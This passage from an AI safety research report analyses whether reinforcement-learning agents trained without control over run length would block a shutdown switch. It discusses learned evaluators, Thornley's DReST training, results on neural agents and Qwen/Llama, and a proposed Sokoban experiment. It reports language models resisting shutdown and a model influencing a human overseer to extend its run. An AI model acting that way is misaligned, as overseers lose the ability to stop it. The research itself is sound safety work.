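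One of the first two conditions can hold without the other. The Sokoban network stores its plans as movements in four directions, so it cannot store a new action such as "block". But if stepping on a certain square lengthened the run, the network could plan a route across that square without representing that effect.

Three of the conditions should become easier to meet as agents become more capable. Considering more actions, predicting their effects better and acting on the result all help an agent do its ordinary work, so training rewards them. Scoring longer runs higher doesn't help in this way when the agent can't affect their length. For a very capable agent, whether the no-gradient argument survives therefore depends largely on whether its evaluator scores longer runs higher.

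### Three evaluators that agree throughout training

In the earlier example, an agent could work fast for 1 a step or slowly for 0.8, in runs that lasted 5 or 10 steps with equal chance. After training it met a new action, "block", which earned nothing for one step and guaranteed a 10-step run. Its search might score plans in any of these ways:

| Evaluator | Fast work | Slow work | Block, then fast work | Does the agent block? |
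|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 7.5 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| Next-step reward | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | No |

Reward per step here means the expected total reward divided by the expected length. All three evaluators rank fast work above slow work, so the agent takes the same actions and earns the same rewards whichever one it has. Even a complete record of its behaviour in training would not show which evaluator it was using.

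A longer or more varied training run would not distinguish an evaluator based on total reward from one based on reward per step either. If the agent can't affect episode length, the expected length in any given situation is the same for every action. Dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change their order, so the two evaluators rank the actions the same way in every task of this kind.

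The same goes for an evaluator that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each step. If it subtracts c per step, working scores 7.5 − 7.5c and blocking scores 9 − 10c, so the agent blocks when c is below 0.6. If it adds 1 per step, blocking scores 19 and working scores 15, so the agent blocks. If it subtracts 1 per step, working scores 0 and blocking scores −1, so the agent works. Length cancels out here for the same reason it cancels out of the policy gradient. Training in which the agent has no influence over length is therefore compatible with an evaluator that strongly favours long runs or one that strongly favours short runs.

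An evaluator that scores actions by next-step reward is easier to rule out. In the earlier example, one kind of work earned nothing for three steps and then 2 per step, for an average return of 9. A next-step evaluator scores that work at 0 and favors fast work, which returns only 7.5, so training would push against the evaluator. Training on any task where planning is worthwhile will tend to eliminate it.

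The same pressure applies to evaluators that look slightly further ahead. An evaluator that counts the reward expected over the next h steps favours blocking the switch only if h is more than 7. As developers train agents on longer tasks, they select against short-sighted evaluators, which would leave the switch alone. Training does not select between evaluators that count total reward and those that count reward per step.

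### Which evaluator would a network learn?

There are two reasons to expect the search to score plans by something close to total reward rather than reward per step. First, if the search reused what the critic had learned, it would give higher scores to situations with more time left. Second, to score plans by reward per step, the network would have to divide by expected length. Expected length was the same for every action during training, so the division would never have changed the network's choices, and training would not have encouraged the network to learn it.

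Seth Herd goes further in his answer to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong. He expects any seriously worrying general AI directed by reinforcement learning to optimise for maximum reward even more than humans do, unless its builders take great care to prevent it. He points out that people use models when they learn, at least for important decisions, so Turner's claim about model-free training doesn't cover them. Herd is predicting how future systems will behave, partly by analogy with people, and he doesn't identify an evaluator inside any trained network.

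The Sokoban network is evidence against assuming that an evaluator copies the return. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it chooses between routes using an easily computed substitute, which leaves out the penalty for each step but usually gives good results.

Another network might find a different substitute. An agent that can't see how long its run will last may have little use for representing that length, and could get by with estimating its progress over the next few dozen steps. A plain sum over a limited horizon seems the most likely evaluator for such an agent, though this is a guess based on simplicity. If it is right, the agent's behaviour towards a shutdown switch could depend on how far ahead its tasks required it to look.

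The kind of goal also matters. An evaluator that counts finished boxes or pages will score a longer run higher as long as there is more to do, while one that checks whether a particular job is done won't score a run higher for continuing afterwards. An agent with the second kind of evaluator might resist shutdown halfway through the job but be indifferent to it once the job is done.

### Does the argument fail outright?

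The simplest response to the no-gradient argument is that "model-free" describes how an agent learned, not what it computes. For reasons unrelated to shutdown, training can reward an agent for predicting the results of actions, comparing those results and getting work done. Together these can be enough to make the agent block shutdown the first time it can.

Some readers of Turner's essay have used the same distinction to object to it. They argue that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that runs its own model-based algorithm, and that this inner algorithm may well pursue reward. Their example comes from meta-reinforcement learning. A recurrent network trained on two levers whose payoffs often swap will switch levers after a few failures, even when its weights are frozen.

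Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. provide the best evidence of such inner planning, but they studied it in games and did not examine shutdown. Applying their findings to the no-gradient argument is an inference.

The inference is sound, because one possible planner that would block is enough to make the argument invalid, but it doesn't show that real planners would block. The recurrent network can handle a new swap because its training included many swaps. An agent trained under the no-gradient argument's assumptions has had no training in which any action changed the length of a run, so it would have to generalise much further.

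### Could part of it survive?

A more cautious view is that the argument is invalid but its conclusion may still hold for many agents. None of the sources defends this view, so what follows is this report's own analysis. Two considerations support the view, one about the evaluator and one about the model.

Anyone who predicts that the policy will resist shutdown has to give a reason to think its learned evaluator sums reward over time. The Sokoban network shows that training on summed reward is not a sufficient reason.

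The model also supports the argument, though less obviously. If no action affected run length in training, an accurate model of training predicts the same chance of each length whatever the planner does. A planner with such a model would expect 5-step and 10-step runs to be equally likely even after blocking shutdown. It would score blocking at (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and working at 7.5, so it would work, even if its evaluator added up reward.

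This is close to what Thornley wants. He argues that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, which roughly means that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. He compares such an agent to a person who is absolutely certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Training in which no agent can affect run length might produce that certainty without any special reward.

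But the certainty would be mistaken once the agent had access to a switch. Thornley and colleagues raise this problem for the related proposal of making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. The agent might discover that the belief is false, or the belief might lead it to other false beliefs that make it less capable. An agent that can read the switch's manual or watch someone else use the switch could quickly learn what it does. A DReST agent doesn't need to be mistaken in this way, because it practises choosing between lengths that it knows it can affect.

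Relying on the evaluator is risky too, even if it scores reward per step. Work that yields reward only after three steps averages 9/7.5 = 1.2 reward per step in ordinary runs and 14/10 = 1.4 in a run that is sure to be long. If the agent could guarantee a long run without wasting a step, this evaluator would score that higher. Blocking scores lower in the original example only because the step it wastes outweighs any gain.

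Thorstad suggests another way an evaluator could be harmless. He questions the assumption that an agent is indifferent to tampering with its button. His example is a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when asked. He thinks the natural explanation is that the dog's unconditional preferences differ from its preferences under certain conditions, such as being asked. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working in general but to stop when asked. That would avoid the problem, but training without any influence over length gives an agent no practice at accepting or refusing such requests, so it would have to get the preference from somewhere else.

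A modest version of the argument survives. Training of this kind does not directly build resistance to shutdown, and the agent might not resist if it happened to learn a suitable evaluator or never realised that it could affect length. Developers can't check either condition by watching the agent in training.

### Should active training replace it?

Thornley doesn't discuss the no-gradient argument as such, but his proposal amounts to replacing it with active training. He presents the proposal as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to train agents either to do what people want or to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

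Thornley's main reason is simplicity. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people prefer. Avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, for example, but avoiding one by doing a good job doesn't. A run's length is much easier to observe, and therefore to reward correctly. He also cites evidence that training instils simple conditions more easily than complex ones.

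*Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that companies could do this by adapting the training environments they already plan to use. They would give agents clear ways to change how long a run lasts, such as ending it, asking for more time or using resources to stay on, and then train them with DReST.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high *safety tax*, meaning that they make models perform worse. The DReST results don't settle whether DReST does this, because they measure performance relative to the length that the agent chose. In one example grid, the best short run collects a coin worth 2 and the best long run collects one worth 4. An ordinary agent that always takes the long run collects 4. A perfect DReST agent collects 3 on average and still gets the maximum usefulness score. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that this measure differs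 from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and leaves testing the latter to future work.

Active training is still the developer's best option of the three, because it doesn't require guessing the agent's evaluator correctly. But it has a similar problem. Training rewards behaviour, so it might make an agent act neutrally without changing what its search favours.

### Does DReST reach the evaluator?

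Thornley's definition of preference and the theorem behind DReST both concern only behaviour. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy optimal over two or more runs chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible at each.

At least two kinds of planner fit that description. One chooses a length at random and then searches for the best run of that length. The other has an evaluator that always scores longer runs higher, but the planner's last layers randomise the choice whenever it resembles one from training. Late layers can override a plan in this way. The final layer of Leela's network, for example, sometimes rejects moves that look-ahead supports. Both planners earn the same reward in training. If the second planner later encounters an unfamiliar way to extend a run, its last layers might not randomise the choice, and it would then pick the longer run.

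Tests in new settings are therefore more informative than results from training. The first DReST agents were tables of action probabilities, each learned for a single grid, so they could not generalize to a new one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained neural networks on many grids, using the actor-critic methods PPO and A2C, and then tested them on grids they had not seen. The best possible score in both columns of the table is 1.

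| Agent | Evenness between lengths | Share of available coins, given the length |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on the new ones. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

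These agents' neutrality only partly carried over. An agent would get an evenness score of 0.75 if it chose one of two lengths 79% of the time in every grid. The same average could also come from agents that chose evenly in some grids and always picked the same length in others. The layouts were new, but the agents always extended a run with the same kind of button as in training. A network could therefore pass by learning to randomise near such buttons, whatever its evaluator favoured.

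After training on choices between runs of fixed length, the language models chose almost evenly on new tasks of the same form. Qwen chose the longer run with probability 0.487 and Llama with probability 0.502. The researchers then gave them a harder test, with options that only changed the odds of each length.

In one of these prompts, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of running for 60,000 steps and scoring 4, and a 40% chance of running for 110,000 steps and scoring 9. It can raise the chance of the long run to 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The average score rises from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximises it should make this trade. A neutral model should refuse, just as a neutral agent would refuse to block.

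Before DReST training, Qwen was more likely than not to take the offer on 59% of such prompts, and Llama on 53%. After training, those figures were about 1% and 0%. If the models had only learned to accept or decline with equal probability whenever length came up, their average probability of accepting would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama's, already below 0.5, fell further.

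Qwen's answers to the control prompts also fit a change in what it favours. It tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at each length, was nearly indifferent when doing so left the score unchanged, and weakly avoided it when doing so made the score worse. Llama's answers fit less well, because it seems to have partly learned to avoid the option itself.

However, the prompts include all the scores, so a model can notice that 3 is less than 4 and 8 is less than 9 without generating or scoring any plans. The mayor's speech also doesn't distinguish a neutral model from one that scores options by points per step. Refusing the offer earns 0.75 points per 10,000 expected steps and accepting earns 0.68, so the second model would also refuse.

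In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompts explicitly told a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, that it could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. That is close to 50%, so randomised outputs explain the result at least as well as a changed evaluator does.

There is reason to hope that DReST would change the internal search itself if training is varied enough, since its updates change the whole network, including any evaluator that scores plans. A rule that randomises one choice is enough when an agent can affect length in only one way, but when there are a hundred ways, a single change to the evaluator may be easier to learn than a hundred such rules. Researchers could test this by varying how many ways of affecting length an agent meets in training, then testing it on a way it has not met.

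### An experiment to decide it

Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but they are a poor choice for the decisive test because they first learned from human writing, which is full of people and machines that try to stay alive. A better subject would be a DRC, the recurrent network from the Sokoban research, trained from scratch under the no-gradient argument's assumptions.

Each existing experiment has some of the necessary parts. The agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* had a button that extended their runs, but it worked during training, and the tests measured the agents' choices, not their plans. The Sokoban researchers can read and edit their agents' plans, but those agents could end a run early by solving the level.

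In one possible design, each run lasts 60 or 120 steps with equal probability. Solving the level or trapping a box doesn't end the run. The agent gets a reward of 0.25 per step for each of the four boxes on a target. For simplicity, suppose a good agent moves all four boxes onto targets at the same moment, after 30 steps, and then gets 1 per step. Its total reward is 30 in a short run and 90 in a long one, or 60 on average.

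At test, the researchers add a switch that guarantees a 120-step run. It should be a floor square that works when the agent steps on it, because the network has no trained output for an entirely new action. If reaching the switch takes d extra steps, the agent earns 90 − d. The longest detour that it accepts would indicate how it scores plans:

| How the search scores plans | Detours the agent accepts |
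|---|---|
| Total reward | Shorter than 30 steps |
| Reward per step | Shorter than 10 steps |
| Separately at each length, as a neutral agent would | None |

These figures ignore discounting, which would have to be weak for the detour to be worth taking. At the 3% a step used in the Sokoban experiments, a 15-step detour would be worth about 7.6 and going straight to the boxes about 10.3, so even an agent that added up discounted reward would ignore the switch. At 0.3% a step, the detour would be worth about 59 and the direct route about 49.

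The harder problem is to let the agent learn what the switch does without giving it any influence over run length in training. A lamp could help if, in half of the training runs, it was green before a long run and red before a short one, and in the other half it stayed dark. Nothing the agent did would affect this lamp, but other switches on the floor would control other lamps that opened doors. At test, the lamp would start dark and the new switch would turn it green. A planner could then combine two things it had learned separately, that switches change lamps and that a green lamp means a long run.

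The network might not manage this, since the parts of the Sokoban network that predict movement are so specialised. If it ignored the switch, the researchers would need to know whether it was neutral about the switch's effect or had failed to learn it. They could train a probe to read the network's estimate of how long the run will last, write a route across the switch into its plan, and see whether the estimate rises.

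If it does, the researchers could test the evaluator by starting two routes in the network's memory, one straight to the boxes and one through the switch. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test, making a long route compete with a short one. The researchers would then repeat the test with a switch that looks the same but isn't connected to the lamp. If the route through the switch survives more often when the switch works, the network's choice of plan depends on length. Finally, they could erase that route and check whether the agent stops going to the switch, which would show whether the plan controls its action.

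Researchers should train several networks from different random starts, because a trained network's response to a new switch depends partly on chance. If the networks took detours to the working switch but not to the disconnected one, the no-gradient argument would be wrong about agents that meet all its assumptions. If the networks predicted that the switch would lengthen the run and still walked past it, that would be the first direct evidence that a planner trained this way can be indifferent to run length. Running the same test on networks trained with DReST, using a kind of switch absent from their training, would help show whether DReST had changed the evaluator or only the final choice.
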